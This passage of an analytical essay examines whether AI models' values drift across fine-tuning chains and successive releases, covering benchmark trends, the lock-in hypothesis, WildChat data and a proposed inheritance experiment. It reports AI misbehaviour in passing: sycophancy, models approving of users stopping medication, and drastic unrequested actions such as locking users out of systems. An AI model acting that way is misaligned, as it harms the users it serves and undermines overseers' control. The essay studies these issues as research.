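Most of the traits that have grown in chains and across releases, such as long answers, hashtags, luck emojis and goblins, are closer to habits than to values. Training on the leaked transcripts led Opus 4 to imagine a situation, but Anthropic's small follow-up experiments suggested that its behavior had not changed more broadly. Surface measures can even move in the wrong direction, as in Liu's chains, where articles repeated a false claim more often while endorsing it less.

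However, training does not separate a model's manner from its aims. A judge that rewards agreement may teach a model a warm tone, a policy of confirming what users believe, or both. In some of Roe and colleagues' fine-tuning chains, sycophancy grew and the models approved of stopping medication, which is more than a change in tone. The goblin case also shows how a reward given in one narrow setting can change behaviour outside it. That case involved a metaphor, but a preference about how to treat people could spread in the same way.

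Anthropic classified the values that Opus 4 expressed in test conversations. An intermediate version shared eight of its ten most common values with Sonnet 3.7. It was also somewhat more likely to "enthusiastically reinforce the user's values", which may include sycophancy. Largely stable values with a small shift towards agreement would be consistent with slow drift, but also equally consistent with two models trained separately on the same specification and slightly different data.

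To count as a value, a trait should persist when questions are reworded or translated, appear even when acting on it means giving up something else the model favours, and show in the model's actions as well as its answers. Hardly any chain experiment has applied all of these tests. The premise that the traits studied are values is the least supported of the four, mainly because researchers have chosen traits that are easy to count.

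### One behaviour measured across several releases

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four openly available model lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, a score changed by 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 in a simulation where only chance differed. Scores fell in 47.5% of the steps between generations.

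If a bias accumulates, a score that moves in one direction should tend to keep moving that way. The published scores allow a rough check, since they include 20 series of three scores, one for each combination of model line and benchmark. Both steps went in the same direction in nine series, and the second step reversed the first in the other 11. For example, Gemma's truthfulness score fell from 44.8% to 35.2% and then to 29.7%, while Qwen's fairness score on one benchmark rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. The scores show no general sign of accumulation, but three generations are few, and a benchmark score reflects ability as well as disposition.

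Anthropic's counts of drastic unrequested actions, such as locking users out of a system, show no steady trend either. In its automated audits, a classifier found 42 cases for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 45 for Sonnet 3.7, 36 for Sonnet 4 and 58 for Opus 4. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out together, but the gap between their counts is larger than the gap between either count and those of the earlier models. Something other than release order must explain most of that difference.

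*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists further comparisons. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Naser traced moral values across released editions of 14 models. Another team tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of these researchers reported how small a change their method could detect.

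Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers given in June and August by a single pinned checkpoint, a version the provider has promised not to alter. One component of the measured bias halved, while another stayed exactly the same. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeated trials. In August, under the settings that best restored its earlier behaviour, it did so in all of them. The author suspects that the software serving the model caused the change. Someone comparing two releases could mistake such a change for value drift.

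Models from different developers have not converged on one set of values either. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people in the moral considerations they relied on, and that the differences were larger for more capable models. This is evidence against a single attractor toward which all developers' models drift, but each company's models could still have their own.

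None of these measurements isolates the effect of inheritance. Fan and colleagues note that successive releases in their data differ in training text, size, instruction tuning and other respects. Any of these differences could cause a change in behaviour, and stable behaviour could mean that drift and correction cancelled out.

### When users are part of the chain

Human data can dilute a bias only while the people who write it remain unaffected by that bias. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models and users reinforce each other's beliefs. A model learns what users think and repeats it to them, the users become more confident, and the next model learns from them. The researchers use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

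In their mathematical version, many users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements of it, and the AI pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI. With *N* participants including the AI, the group locks in on a false value if

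(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side, which corresponds to *r* in the simple model, is the factor by which an opinion grows when it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, and the amplified opinion soon outweighs new measurements, which arrive at a constant rate. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25 and the group finds the truth.

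The theorem assumes that people never learn the AI is repeating them and that the AI has no evidence of its own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources of AI ability work against the predicted effect, and that people discount individual opinions when a group is large. The theorem also concerns a question with a true answer. For moral beliefs, it would predict growing confidence but provide no standard for judging the result false.

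They also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, discussing four topics from an online debating forum. In every round, an authority played by the same model summarised the agents' beliefs, and the agents revised their views after reading the summary. On all four topics, beliefs ended close to one extreme. In the example about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average belief rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

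The agents in this prompt chain had instructions on how far to trust the authority and received no new evidence. GPT-4.1-Nano played every part, so the extremes may be attractors of that model rather than a result of mutual reinforcement. Running the agents without the authority, or with an authority from another model family, would help separate these explanations.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers then looked for a sudden change in the trend's slope on the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three.

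An analysis that followed the most active 1% of users over time found effects in the same direction on all six measures of variety, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Three dates is also a very small sample, and the researchers say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different tasks, for example. The measure tracks which topics people raise, so users could discuss fewer topics without changing their opinions. The data are compatible with a feedback loop but do not show that a later model learned a belief that an earlier one had strengthened.

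If the loop exists, it weakens the best argument against drift. In the simple model with 30% human data, if people have absorbed half of the current bias, the chain settles at 6.4 instead of 3.8. If they have absorbed all of it, the chain settles at 20, as it would without human data, but takes longer to get there. Text written before the models spread, or by people who rarely use them, would still counteract the bias.

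### The experiment that would test the prediction

A good test would estimate *r* and *s* for a value that matters, such as willingness to mislead a user who wants reassurance. Researchers would take models that show the trait at low, medium and high levels, train a successor from each, and plot each successor's score against its predecessor's. The slope of the fitted line would be *r* and the intercept would be *s*. They could then use the first few generations to predict the trait's level in the tenth, and check the prediction.

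To isolate inheritance, researchers would need to compare two arms with the same starting weights, judge and amount of data. Each generation would learn from its predecessor's outputs in one arm, and from new outputs of a fixed ancestor in the other. If both arms drift equally, the judge is responsible. If the first arm drifts further, the difference is due to what builds up along the chain. Further arms could carry over the weights, add fresh human data or include a written specification, since real development differs most from existing experiments in these conditions.

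Long chains are worth the training they require. Suppose that in each generation inheritance adds 2 points, with r = 0.9, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 4 points. Detecting the difference after one generation with 80% reliability would take about 63 runs per arm, or 126 rounds of training for two arms. After ten generations, seven runs per arm would be enough, or 140 rounds. The longer design takes about the same amount of training and also shows whether the bias accumulates.

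Researchers should fix the scoring plan in advance. The plan should cover several system prompts and languages, choices in which the value conflicts with another goal, and actions as well as answers. People who do not know which generation produced each output should check the automatic judge's scores.

A developer could run a smaller version of this experiment on a real release. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI could have trained four copies of the same starting model: one with both the goblin-friendly reward and the goblin-filled data, one with only the reward, one with only the data, and one with neither. If goblins had become more common in the outputs of the copy with only the data, OpenAI would have had direct evidence that a successor can inherit a habit from its predecessors' outputs after the original incentive is gone. The same comparison would work for sycophancy or any other measurable trait,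 and repeating it over several releases would show whether the inherited part grows.
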